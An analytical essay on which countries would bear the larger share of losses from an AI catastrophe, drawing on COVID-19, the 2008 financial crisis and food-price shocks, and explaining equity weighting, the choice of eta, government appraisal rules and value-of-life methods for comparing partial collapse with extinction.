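Deaton (2021), in *COVID-19 and Global Income Inequality*, found that national income per person fell more in richer countries than in poorer ones between 2019 and 2020. In 2020 most economists would have guessed that COVID-19 would hit poor countries hardest. Countries with more deaths had larger falls in income, and poorer countries recorded fewer deaths per person, though they may have missed more of their deaths. To check that the pandemic caused the pattern, Deaton compared forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made before the pandemic with forecasts from October 2020.

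The income gap between countries narrowed in 2020 if every country counts equally, but it widened if countries are weighted by population, largely because incomes fell in India. China's growth did not offset this, because China is no longer a poor country by world standards. The IMF's *Examining income inequality* (2021) adds that without India, the population-weighted gap would have kept shrinking, as it had since the 1990s. The population-weighted result is the relevant one here because equity weighting counts people. An AI disaster could affect poor countries just as unevenly, and whether it hit India or China might matter more than any general rule about income.

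*Pandemic divergence* (Filippini and Levy Yeyati, 2022) compares the IMF's output forecasts from before the pandemic with those of October 2021. It confirms Deaton's result that richer countries lost more in 2020, but finds that poorer countries lose more when both sets of forecasts are extended to 2030. The world's total loss over that period comes to about 54% of a year's output, and only about an eighth of it fell in 2020. The IMF expected world output in 2024 to be 3% below its path without the pandemic, and output in developing countries to be 6% below.

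Their regressions help explain the reversal. Richer countries had more recorded deaths per person, which made their shock larger. Among countries with similar death rates, the richer ones lost somewhat less output even in 2020. Richer countries were better able to cope, but their higher death rates hid this until economies started to recover.

Government support explains some of that advantage. Rich countries spent far more on it, and Filippini and Levy Yeyati find that it reduced the virus's effect on output. Informal work, meaning work without a registered employer or a contract, explains even more. Once they account for informal work, a country's initial income adds little to the explanation. Much of the emergency support went through registered firms and their employees, so street vendors and casual labourers often got nothing. The same would probably happen after an AI disaster, particularly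 if governments had to rely on damaged records to find people who needed help.

The ten-year losses are forecasts from 2021, though, and income explains only about 4% of the variation between countries. Filippini and Levy Yeyati also warn that output figures leave out the cost of government support. Rich countries borrowed much of the money and will have to repay it, so the comparison understates their losses. The pandemic makes it plausible that poorer countries lose more in the long run, but we can't tell from it how much more.

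### The financial crisis

The crisis of 2008 began with bad mortgage debt in the United States and spread through American and European banks. In 2009 the combined output of advanced economies shrank, while that of developing economies kept growing, but more slowly. If a damage share means the loss in the first year or two, the 2008 crisis is the clearest case of rich countries losing more.

In *The Cross-Country Incidence of the Global Crisis*, Lane and Milesi-Ferretti (2010) looked for pre-crisis features of countries that would explain how severe the crisis became in each. A country's level of development helped to explain this, as did rapid growth in private lending, a current account deficit (which has to be financed from abroad) and openness to trade. A poor country with few banks and little foreign borrowing had less to lose when lending stopped. International risk sharing, such as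 owning foreign assets, did little to protect a country's domestic spending from a fall in its own output.

An economic collapse caused by AI trading systems could look similar at first. The systems would do most of their trading in New York, London and other rich financial centres, and the banks that lent against falling shares would mostly be there too. People in poor countries would feel the collapse later, as orders for their exports fell sharply and relatives abroad lost their jobs.

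However, governments stopped the 2008 crisis before most people in rich countries lost access to their savings. A collapse too large for any government to rescue its banks would last longer, and the pandemic suggests that poorer countries do worse as a crisis goes on. A slower disaster caused by job losses could also start outside the richest countries. Call centres in the Philippines and software firms in India sell office work to foreign customers, who might replace that work with AI before they replaced their own staff.

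### Power, farms and food

Neither the pandemic nor the financial crisis cut off electricity or destroyed machines. No year-long infrastructure failure has ever hit many countries at once, so we have to use how people live, trade and farm to estimate which countries would lose more.

Dollar losses from a global cyberattack are a poor guide to damage shares. The United States would almost certainly rank near the top in dollars lost, since its economy is huge and much of it runs on software. But if an attack stopped a small country's only large port, that country could lose a big part of its consumption while adding very little to the world total. Criminals who want a ransom have reason to choose rich victims, but malicious code can spread to anyone who runs the same software.

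Farming gives a stronger reason to expect larger losses in rich countries. A grain farm in Iowa needs diesel, factory-made fertiliser, pesticides and new seed every year. If refineries and chemical plants stopped for long, its harvest would fall steeply once stocks ran out. A farmer who works by hand and saves seed depends much less on industry. To use invented numbers, the Iowa farm's yield might fall by half, from 10 tonnes a hectare to 5, while the hand-worked farm's fell by a tenth, from 2 tonnes to 1.8.

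A smaller harvest doesn't necessarily cause hunger where the crop is grown, however. The Iowa farm still grows nearly three times as much per hectare, and Americans could eat some of the grain that they now export or feed to animals. The people who used to buy the exports would go without, and many of them live in poorer countries. The country that lost the most grain might therefore not be the one where people ate less.

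Something like this happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Both countries are large grain exporters, and the prices of wheat, fertiliser and fuel jumped worldwide. Poor families lose a larger share of their income when food prices rise. If food prices rise by a fifth, a household that spends half its budget on food needs another 10% of its budget to eat as before, while one that spends a tenth on food needs only 2% more. This five-to-one gap is larger than the one in the two-country example. Farmers who sell more food than they buy gain from higher prices, but city-dwellers and landless labourers don't.

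A nuclear war that AI helped to start would first devastate the countries where the bombs fell, and several of the most likely targets are rich. If smoke in the atmosphere then reduced harvests elsewhere, governments might ban food exports to feed their own people. Countries that import much of their food, including rich ones such as Japan, would then face shortages. As long as some trade continued, Japan could outbid a poorer importer. If trade stopped altogether, how much food a country could grow would matter more than its income.

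### Dependence on AI itself

A country could also suffer because it had come to depend on AI services that then failed or became too dangerous to use. Early and heavy users would lose most at first. A rich country's hospitals, for example, might have handed scheduling to AI agents and let go the staff who used to do it, while a clinic that still keeps paper records would carry on as usual.

Measures of AI preparedness can mislead if they are read as measures of resilience to an AI disaster. The IMF's index, for example, was designed to show which countries are ready to benefit from AI. It scores them on such things as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation, and richer countries tend to score higher. A country with a high score may have good engineers and competent regulators, who would help it recover, but it may also use AI heavily, which would increase the damage.

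Poorer countries have a different weakness, because most would rent AI from foreign companies. If computing became scarce after a failure, those companies might serve customers at home first, or their governments might order them to. A poor country that had used AI to make up for a shortage of doctors or teachers would have few people to replace it. This dependence matters little while adoption is low but could matter a great deal later, so the countries that would lose most today may not be the ones that would lose most in ten years.

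### What to assume about the order of losses

A damage share of 40% in the poorer country and 10% in the richer one is possible, particularly if food supplies failed, but this gap is a pessimistic assumption. Evidence from natural disasters suggests a ratio nearer to two to one. In a short digital failure or a banking crisis, the richer country could easily lose the larger share, so any calculation that uses the example should also test that case.

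The table gives the likely order for each kind of disaster. "Measured" means the order rests on recorded losses, "modelled" means it comes from a simulation or forecast, and "guessed" means it rests only on the kind of reasoning given above.

| Disaster | Who probably loses the larger share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Floods, storms and earthquakes | Poorer countries in well-being, with little difference in physical damage between the richest and poorest groups | Modelled |
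| Pandemic, first year | Richer countries, though India also lost heavily | Measured |
| Pandemic, over ten years | Poorer countries | Modelled |
| Financial crisis that starts in rich countries, first two years | Richer countries | Measured |
| Financial collapse that lasts for years | Poorer countries | Guessed |
| Failure of power and payments for a few days | Richer countries | Guessed |
| Failure of power and payments for a year | Poorer countries, if help from abroad stops | Guessed |
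| Loss of fuel and fertiliser for farming | Richer countries in harvests, poorer importers in food eaten | Guessed |
| Sharp rise in food prices | Poorer countries that import food | Guessed |
| Nuclear war | The countries attacked, then food importers | Guessed |
| Failure of AI services | Richer countries now, less clear as poorer ones adopt AI | Guessed |

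## How does equity weighting work, and what are the objections?

A damage share measures the fraction of consumption that a disaster removes, but not how much that loss harms people. Equity weights account for that harm. The usual weights work well for small losses, such as those from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, but they understate the harm from a disaster that takes 40% of someone's consumption.

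### Deriving the weight

The derivation starts from a utility function in which η is the same at every income:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ln(c) when η = 1

Its slope is marginal utility, u′(c) = c^(−η). A small loss of Δ dollars therefore lowers a person's utility by about c^(−η) × Δ. Dividing by the marginal utility of someone on the reference income, c_ref, turns this back into money:

c^(−η) × Δ / c_ref^(−η) = (c_ref / c)^η × Δ

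The factor in front of Δ is the equity weight. It is the number of dollars someone on the reference income would have to lose to suffer as much as this person does from losing one dollar.

| Income as a share of the reference | Weight at η = 1 | Weight at η = 1.4 | Weight at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| One third | 3 | 4.7 | 9 |
| One tenth | 10 | 25 | 100 |

The choice of η affects the weight given to very poor people much more than the weight given to moderately poor people. Raising η from 1 to 2 doubles the weight of someone with half the reference income, but multiplies the weight of someone with a tenth of that income by ten.

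At η = 1, only the fraction of consumption lost matters. In *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) give the example of a $10 loss to a person who consumes $100, which counts as much as a $1,000 loss to a person who consumes $10,000. If an AI disaster took a tenth of everyone's consumption, each person's loss would therefore count the same in Malawi as in Sweden. At η = 2, losing the same fraction counts ten times as much for someone who consumes a tenth as much.

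### The reference income sets the unit

Suppose the person on $40,000 could pay $3,000 for equipment that would prevent the poorer person's entire $1,600 loss. Without weighting, the purchase isn't worthwhile, because the cost exceeds the benefit. With η = 1 and a reference income of $40,000, the weighted cost is $3,000 and the weighted benefit is $16,000. With a reference income of $4,000, they are $300 and $1,600. The benefit is 5.3 times the cost in both cases, because changing the reference income multiplies both sums by the same factor.

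This only works if the analyst weights all costs and benefits using the same reference income. An analyst who compared the $1,600 benefit in the second version with the unweighted $3,000 cost would wrongly reject the purchase. Mixing weighted and unweighted amounts can also lead an analyst to approve a bad purchase. If the poorer person had to pay $2,000 for the equipment, they would lose money, since it saves them only $1,600. But an analyst who compared the weighted benefit of $16,000 with the unweighted cost of $2,000 would conclude that the equipment was well worth buying.

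The choice of unit can greatly change published figures without changing the severity of the harm they describe. *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2009) found that weighted estimates of climate damage differ by two orders of magnitude depending on which region's income is the reference. The extinction-equivalent (R) avoids this problem because it divides one welfare loss by another, so the reference income cancels out.

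### Why the simple weight fails for large losses

Under the simple weight, every lost dollar counts for what a dollar was worth to the person before the disaster. This is accurate enough for a small loss, but it understates a large one because each further dollar lost does more harm than the one before. Zito Guerriero and colleagues warn of the same problem in climate economics, where multiplying the damage from one tonne of emissions by a large number of tonnes understates the harm.

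The exact loss is the person's utility before the disaster minus their utility after it:

u(c) − u((1−d)c)

At η = 1, the utility loss is −ln(1−d), which doesn't depend on income, so losing 40% of income lowers a rich person's utility by the same amount as a poor person's. At η = 2, the loss is (1/c) × d/(1−d), so losing the same share lowers utility ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income.

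The next table compares the exact loss with the simple one. Both are in years of the person's own consumption, valued at what a dollar was worth to them before the disaster. The value of a life-year (v) uses the same unit. On this scale, the simple loss equals the damage share.

| Damage share | Simple loss | Exact loss, η = 1 | Exact loss, η = 1.4 | Exact loss, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.111 |
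| 40% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.61 | 2.26 | 4.00 |

For a 10% loss, the simple method understates the harm by at most a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the damage share itself. For an 80% loss, it counts only half the harm at η = 1 and a fifth at η = 2.

In the two-country example, the simple method counts the poorer person's loss as 4 times the richer person's at η = 1, 10 times at η = 1.4 and 40 times at η = 2. The exact method gives ratios of about 4.8, 13 and 60. The simple method therefore understates the difference between a country that loses a little and one that loses a lot.

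Large losses can also help test whether a value of η is believable. Suppose the poorer person loses 80%, falling from $4,000 a year to $800. At η = 1, that is as bad as the richer person falling from $40,000 to $8,000. At η = 2, it is as bad as the richer person falling from $40,000 to about $980. Anyone who finds the second comparison far-fetched has a reason to prefer a lower η.

Under the formulas, losing everything is also infinitely bad if η is 1 or more, because the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Zito Guerriero and colleagues describe a related 2009 result by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which the expected damage from climate change can become infinite if people are averse to risk and extreme losses are likely enough. A comparison with extinction therefore needs a finite value for death, and the formula should apply only to people who still have enough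 to live on.

### What climate economists found

Climate economists mostly use equity weights to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A single tonne barely changes anyone's income, so the simple weight is appropriate. Christian Azar and Thomas Sterner published an early equity-weighted estimate in 1996. Anthoff and colleagues later found that weighting raises the estimates substantially and can change their sign. This can happen if rich countries gain more dollars from some warming than poor countries lose, because the poor countries' losses may exceed those gains once both are weighted.

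Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) found the nearly eightfold increase mentioned earlier, using η = 1.4. They estimated damage country by country with the GIVE climate model and gave each country a weight based on its average income. To isolate the effect of the weights, they compared each weighted result with an unweighted one that treated risk and the future the same way. Weighting raised the social cost of carbon roughly four- to tenfold for values of η between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25-fold for η = 2.

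The weighted cost at η = 1.4 ranges from $400 to more than $1,300 a tonne, depending on how much the analyst discounts future well-being simply because it comes later. The US Environmental Protection Agency's unweighted estimate was $190.

But the factor of eight partly reflects the choice of unit. Prest and colleagues used American income as the reference, and the median American is richer than about 90% of the world's people, so almost everyone else gets a weight above one. They point out that with a poorer country as the reference, the weighted figure could be lower than the unweighted one. The factor of eight is right for comparing worldwide damage with costs that typical Americans pay, but it isn't a general multiplier that can be applied to an AI catastrophe.

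Weighting also changes the best policy much less than it changes the social cost of carbon. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, uses another climate model, RICE, to compare carbon prices set using Negishi weights, which cancel the extra value of a dollar to a poor person, with prices set by counting everyone's utility equally. If all countries must share one carbon price, counting utility equally raises the best price for 2025 by only about 15%. Poorer countries often suffer more from warming, but they would also have to pay the carbon price, and counting utility equally gives more weight to both burdens. If rich countries can have higher carbon prices than poor ones, total emissions fall by 21%.

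Lang also proves that counting utility equally can raise or lower the shared price. It raises the price only if poorer countries would choose a higher worldwide price than richer countries would. In his simulations they would, mainly because of Africa, whose preferred price is more than twice that of the United States. AI policy involves a similar trade-off, because slowing AI down could protect poor countries from a catastrophe but also reduce their growth.

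Despite this, few climate economists now use the weights. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon. Almost 40% of those published between 2000 and 2005 used some form of equity weighting, compared with under 5% of those published between 2020 and 2025. Most estimates instead use average consumption, usually for the whole world, which treats people alive at the same time as if they all had the same income. This doesn't show that equity weights are wrong, but it does mean that a weighted AI loss isn't directly comparable with a typical published figure for climate damage.

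### What governments do

For a little over a year, the US federal government allowed its agencies to use equity weights. Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of a new regulation. The office proposed a revision in April 2023, and the final version that November kept the draft's provisions on weighting, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The revised circular suggested an η of 1.4. Agencies did not have to use weights, but those that did had to apply them to all costs and benefits. They could present the weighted result as their main finding or as a check on the unweighted one.

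In the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* of 31 January 2025, President Trump told the budget director to revoke the new circular and bring back the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025). Under the older version, agencies are supposed to focus on effects on American citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Later White House guidance limited the use of the social cost of carbon itself. Cases where agencies need to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions "will be few to none", according to the guidance as quoted in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric to Side Burner*.

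The German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has recommended equity weighting since 2007. Its current handbook, *Handbuch Umweltkosten* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025), puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at €990 if future well-being counts as much as present well-being, and at €345 if it counts for 1% less with each year of delay. The handbook uses German income as the reference, so it values the damage as if the whole world were as rich as Germany. A loss in a country with a tenth of Germany's average income gets ten times the weight of the same loss in Germany, which corresponds to η = 1.

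**United Kingdom.** British policy is harder to compare because HM Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), mostly looks at effects within the country. It defines a proposal's social value as its value to UK residents, and it includes distributional effects. Prest and colleagues list the UK among the countries that allow equity weights. The new edition repeats that distributional analysis is important but adds no major new guidance on it, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*. Under this approach, a British official could give extra weight to a poor household in Hull but would normally leave a poor household in Malawi out of the calculation.

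### Keeping efficiency and redistribution apart

One common objection is that equity weights mix the question of whether a rule makes the economy more efficient with the question of whether the right people gain. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of the eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft, argues that a benefit–cost analysis should answer the first question and leave politicians to weigh it against the second. A single weighted total doesn't show whether a rule passed because its benefits were large or because they went to poor people.

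The $3,000 equipment passes the weighted test even though it costs $1,400 more than the loss it prevents. If the richer person instead gave the poorer one $1,600 in cash after the disaster, the poorer person would be just as well off and the richer one would save $1,400. An economist who cares about efficiency might therefore recommend sending money instead of buying the equipment.

That answer works only if someone sends the money. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's reply to the Kaldor–Hicks test, which asks only whether the winners could compensate the losers. Sen replied that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, since everyone is then better off, and that otherwise it justifies harming some people for the benefit of others. Eser and colleagues also say that weights would be unnecessary if polluters promptly compensated their victims, which they consider unrealistic.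 Such compensation would be even less realistic after a worldwide AI disaster, when possible donors would have losses of their own.

Cordes's more modest proposal is easier to accept. He wants analysts who use weights to publish the unweighted result first and the weighted one afterwards. This takes almost no extra work, and it lets readers see how much of the conclusion depends on the weights. For an AI catastrophe, analysts would report each country's damage share and dollar loss before combining them into one figure.

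### One number for risk, time and inequality

Another objection is that nobody knows the right value of η. Cordes agrees with several commenters on the draft that the idea that marginal utility falls as income rises rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence. He adds that even if it holds for one person whose income rises, it need not hold between two people with different incomes.

Published estimates of η vary. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and uses 1.0. For someone with a tenth of the reference income, these values produce weights of 10, 20 and 32, so a small difference in η can triple the weight.

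Another difficulty is that η determines how much future losses count, as well as how much risk and inequality matter. If incomes grow by 2% a year, they double in about 35 years. At η = 1.4, an economist would count a dollar lost then as worth about 38 cents today, because the people who lose it will be twice as rich. Equity weighting applies the same factor to a dollar lost by someone who is twice as rich today.

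These roles can work against each other. Prest and colleagues found that as η rises from zero, the weighted social cost of carbon first falls, because losses to richer future generations count for less, and then rises once the extra weight on poor countries outweighs this effect. Something similar could happen in a model of AI risk. A higher η makes people less willing to gamble on faster growth, but it also gives more weight to poor people, who may need that growth most. If an economist raised η and the acceptable risk of catastrophe changed, they couldn't easily tell which effect was responsible.

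Economists can separate the roles of η. Prest and colleagues, for example, kept η the same for risk and time while adding or removing the equity weights. Zito Guerriero and colleagues mention models that instead use different values of η for different roles. They add that whether to do so is an ethical question, since some economists think an income gap should count the same between two countries as between two generations.

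Uncertainty about η is a good reason to show results for several values, but not to drop the weights. Dropping them treats η as zero, which is outside the range of estimates. Dropping them is also inconsistent in models that discount the future because people will be richer. Lang cites Elizabeth Stanton's criticism that climate models with Negishi weights accept falling marginal utility between generations but suppress it between countries. If a dollar matters less to a rich person in 2060 than to a poorer person today, it should presumably also matter less to a Swede than to a Malawian today.

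### Whose losses count

A national government might accept everything above and still object that its job is to protect its own citizens. Economists call the question of whose gains and losses an analysis includes *standing*. With American income as the reference and η = 1.4, a country with a third of that income gets a weight of nearly 5. An American agency using that weight would approve a rule that cost average Americans $4 for every dollar of damage it prevented in that country. Many voters would object, even those who give generously to charity.

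Prest and colleagues describe three ways for a government to value losses to people abroad. It can ignore them, count each dollar lost the same as a dollar lost by its own citizens, or apply weights that are mostly above one. Moving from the first option to the second can change the social cost of carbon about tenfold, and moving from the second to the third can change it just as much.

As a compromise, Cordes suggests that an agency could ask how much Americans would pay to prevent harm to people in other countries. Research suggests they would pay something, but less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit abroad. He would therefore treat the full value of benefits abroad as an upper limit and also show lower values. This respects voters' wishes, but it makes the value assigned to a Malawian family's loss depend on how much Americans care about it.

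Whose losses count (standing) is a separate question from how much weight each loss gets. A government could count foreigners' losses without giving them higher weights, or apply weights only among its own citizens, as British appraisals can. The objection to counting foreigners is strong when a national regulator is deciding how much of its citizens' money to spend, but much weaker when the task is to compare a partial catastrophe with human extinction. Extinction kills people in every country, so the comparison makes sense only if it also includes the partial catastrophe's losses in every country.

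### Poor people in rich countries

When weights are based on country averages, losses in a country get the same weight however rich or poor the people who bear them are. Suppose half the people in the richer country consume $60,000 a year and half consume $20,000. The average is still $40,000, so a dollar lost by any of them gets a weight of 1, but at η = 1 a dollar lost by someone who consumes $20,000 should get a weight of 2. A dollar lost by a surgeon in the poorer country who consumes $40,000 should get a weight of 1, but it gets a weight of 10 under the country average.

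The usual remedy is more detailed data. Anthoff and colleagues found that using national instead of regional figures can more than double estimates of the weighted damage from climate change, depending on how unequal incomes are within each region. Prest and colleagues expect that dividing countries into smaller groups would raise their estimates further. But more detail could either widen or narrow the gap between a rich and a poor country's weighted losses. If the poorest people in the rich country suffered most, for example, more detail would increase that country's weighted loss and narrow the gap.

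Averages can also hide how unevenly losses fall, which matters most in a catastrophe. Suppose everyone in a country has the same income, and an AI disaster removes 40% of total consumption. If everyone loses 40%, the exact loss per person at η = 1 is 0.51 years of consumption. If half the people lose 80% and the other half lose nothing, the average loss per person rises to 0.80. At η = 2, the same uneven split triples the average loss, from 0.67 to 2. The World Bank's researchers can estimate this spread for floods and storms, but for an AI disaster, an analyst would have to guess which households lost power, wages or food, and for how long.

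## How can a partial collapse be compared with everyone's death?

Equity weights let an economist compare a dollar lost in Malawi with a dollar lost in Sweden. To compare a partial collapse with extinction, the economist also has to decide how much lost consumption is as bad as a death, and whether that amount is the same in every country.

### Turning deaths into lost consumption

Most economic models of catastrophes count only lost consumption and leave out deaths. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) shows how to include them. Its main case is a pandemic like the Spanish flu of 1918–19, which killed 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but hardly changed what the survivors consumed.

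Martin and Pindyck use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to put a finite figure on death. Treating a dead person as someone who consumes nothing doesn't work, because a single death would then outweigh any loss of income when η is 1 or more.

They write the VSL as s times a person's lifetime consumption. Estimates of s range from about 3 to 10, and they use 7. An American who consumes $41,000 a year for forty years consumes about $1.6 million, so the VSL is about $11 million. Dividing both figures by forty shows that a year of life is worth about seven times a year's consumption, so s measures the same thing as v. The value of 7 for s is an average from VSL studies, while the value of 6 for v comes from Jones's model.

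For a small risk, the VSL is the utility a person loses by dying, divided by the value of a dollar to that person. Marginal utility is c^(−η), so a death costs s × c^(1−η) in utility. Martin and Pindyck then ask how far a living person's consumption would have to fall to do the same harm. They call the fraction left over ε (epsilon):

ε = [1 + s(η−1)]^(1/(1−η))

With s = 7 and η = 2, ε is 1/8, so dying is as bad as dropping from $40,000 a year to $5,000 for all the years the person would otherwise have lived.

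If a disaster kills a share m of the population at random, the average utility loss is m times the loss from one death. The equally bad fall in everyone's consumption is:

1 − [1 + m × s(η−1)]^(1/(1−η))

For m = 5%, this comes to 26%, so a pandemic about as deadly as the Spanish flu would be as bad as everyone losing about a quarter of their consumption, even if the survivors' consumption did not fall. The table uses s = 7 and η = 2. Martin and Pindyck give the figures for 5% and 10%, and the others follow from their formula.

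| Share of people killed | Equally bad fall in everyone's consumption |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 100% | 87.5% |

When few people die, the fall in consumption that would do equal harm is several times the share killed, but when 90% die, it is smaller than the share killed. This is because each extra death adds the same amount of harm, while each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. If everyone loses 87.5% of their consumption, the harm equals that of everyone's death, and under the formula a deeper cut would be worse than extinction. Martin and Pindyck explain that the value of a statistical life (VSL) limits the harm from death, while nothing limits the harm from lost consumption. The result that deeper cuts are worse than extinction is a side effect of the utility function, not evidence about whether destitute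 people would rather be dead.

The choice of s matters too. Killing 5% of people is as bad as a 13% fall in consumption if s = 3, and as bad as a 33% fall if s = 10.

A harder problem is that the VSL is estimated from small risks. Martin and Pindyck cite a 2018 study by Hugonnier and colleagues, who estimated a VSL of about $8.4 million but found that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck defend using the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic poses a small risk to each person. That defence also applies to a 1% chance of extinction from AI, but it would be much weaker for a 50% chance.

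They also assume that everyone consumes the same amount before the disaster. In their model, the loss from a death depends on how rich the person was, which they say would be a problem when comparing countries. Applying the method to rich and poor countries therefore requires an assumption they did not make.

### Defining the extinction-equivalent

To calculate the extinction-equivalent (R) for several countries, let N be a country's population, m the share of its people who die, A the welfare of a year alive there and L the welfare that a survivor loses. Then:

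R = sum of N × [m × A + (1−m) × L] / sum of N × A

L is the exact loss in utility, u(c) − u((1−d)c). The numerator and denominator cover the same year, so the fraction doesn't account for how long the survivors take to recover.

Suppose a war in a world of equally rich people kills 5% of them, and each survivor loses 20% of a year's consumption. With v = 6 and η = 2, the deaths are equivalent to a loss of 0.30 years of consumption per person, and the survivors' losses add another 0.24. The equivalent loss from everyone's death would be 6, so R is about 0.09, and eleven such wars would be about as bad as extinction if we count only that one year.

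When countries have different incomes, L still follows directly from η and the damage share, but calculating A requires a judgment about how a year of life on $4,000 compares with a year on $40,000. To extend the method, economists could value a life-year at the same multiple of each person's own consumption, give every life-year the same value, or use a single utility function for everyone.

### A multiple of each person's own consumption

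The smallest change to Martin and Pindyck's method is to apply it country by country. With v = 6, a year of life is worth $240,000 to the person on $40,000 and $24,000 to the person on $4,000. The equity weight then converts both sums into welfare.

At η = 1 the two life-years count the same. At η = 1.4 the poorer person's counts 2.5 times as much as the richer person's, and at η = 2 it counts ten times as much. This is because both people are assumed to be willing to give up the same fraction of their consumption for a bit more safety. At η = 2 that fraction is a ten times larger sacrifice for the poorer person, and the calculation treats the larger sacrifice as a sign that the poorer person has more to lose.

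Equity weights have little effect on R here. Suppose both people lose 40% of a year's consumption. At η = 1, the exact loss is 0.51 years of consumption for each of them, and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, so R is 0.085 for each person and for the two together, with or without weights. The poorer person's weight multiplies their loss from the collapse and their loss from death by the same factor, so it cancels.

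The weights change R only if damage shares differ between countries; differences in income alone are not enough. If poorer countries lose the larger share, as in the two-country example, the weights raise R because they give those countries more influence on the average. If richer countries lose the larger share, as they might in a short digital failure, the weights lower R.

### Does the value of a life rise in proportion to income?

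Valuing life at a fixed multiple of consumption is right only if the VSL is proportional to income. Economists test this by estimating the *income elasticity* of the VSL, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%, and checking whether it equals 1.

Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, uses 1, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did in 2023, and cites several reviews that treat it as standard. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.6. Shimberg (2023), in *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon*, a Yale undergraduate thesis, reports that estimates in the studies behind the White House's 2023 draft guidance on regulation ranged from 0.5 to 1.44.

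That range makes a big difference for someone with a tenth of American income. Starting from an American VSL of $10 million:

| Income elasticity | VSL at a tenth of the income | Value of a life-year, as a multiple of own consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.2 million | 19 |
| 1 | $1 million | 6 |
| 1.44 | $360,000 | 2.2 |

If the elasticity is 0.5 instead of 1, death is about three times as bad for the poorer person relative to a given loss of consumption. Compared with the death of everyone in the poorer country, a collapse there would then be about a third as bad as it is at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 1.44, it would be almost three times as bad as at 1.

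There is little direct evidence from poor countries to settle this. VSL estimates don't exist for every country, so Bressler scales the American figure by income, as the EPA did. Martin and Pindyck mention that Córdoba and Ripoll used a more flexible utility function and found a higher value of life than earlier estimates had in poor countries, but not in rich ones. Applying the 6 to someone on $4,000 is therefore an extrapolation.

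Bressler shows that equity weights make lives count equally only if the elasticity η equals the income elasticity of the VSL. A higher η gives a poor person's life a greater weighted value than a rich person's, and a lower η gives it a smaller one.

### One value for every life

Many people would skip this adjustment and give every life the same value. Governments often do so within their own borders. Bressler notes that American and British agencies use one average VSL for the whole population, regardless of the income of the people at risk.

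The 1995 dispute at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) arose because economists had not done this between countries. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that the draft chapter valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer developing ones. Delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of it at a meeting in Geneva that July. They wanted a common value, preferably the higher one.

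David Pearce, the economist who led the chapter, refused to revise it. He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said the IPCC had not asked his team for one. He also saw no scientific basis for using the rich-country figure everywhere. Michael Grubb, another IPCC author, recalled in Prospect's *stick to the target* that the confrontation "came closer than anything else to wrecking the IPCC". By Grubb's account, Pearce became the only convening lead author ever to dissent officially from the governments' summary of his own chapter.

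Grubb thought the governments were basically right. He argued that valuing lives by local income makes sense when a government chooses between projects for its own people, because it reflects what they can afford, but makes much less sense when one country's emissions kill people in another.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a common value would change the results. David Pearce said that averaging the values would make little difference to the study's conclusions. Times Higher Education reported that, according to the revised summary, valuing all lives equally would have reversed the study's conclusion. The two sides may have had different common values in mind. In the two-country example, everyone's death costs $264,000 for each year, whether each life-year has its own dollar value or both have the average value of $132,000. If both have the richer person's value, it costs $480,000.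 Averaging doesn't change the dollar cost of extinction, and it changes the cost of a partial catastrophe only if the catastrophe kills a larger share of people in some countries than in others.

The IPCC's next major report, in 2001, described the use of an average VSL for all countries, which one estimate put at about a million euros. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* adds that this is equivalent to using income weights with η = 1. In the example, the weights relative to the average income of $22,000 are 5.5 for the poorer person and 0.55 for the richer person. Multiplying $24,000 by 5.5 and $240,000 by 0.55 gives the same value, $132,000.

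Above η = 1, equal values no longer match the weighted ones, and using them can give absurd results. Suppose every life-year counts as much as six years of an American's consumption. At η = 2, losing 37.5% of a year's consumption would then be as bad for the person on $4,000 as being dead for that year, and the 40% loss in the two-country example would be worse than death. That 40% loss counts as about a quarter of a death at η = 1.4 and less than a tenth at η = 1.

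An analyst could avoid this by basing the common value on what poorer people would give up for safety. But at η = 2, basing it on the person on $4,000 makes every death count ten times as much, which cuts R for a collapse without deaths to a tenth of its previous value. The moral principle that all lives are equal is clear, but it doesn't determine how much consumption a life is worth.

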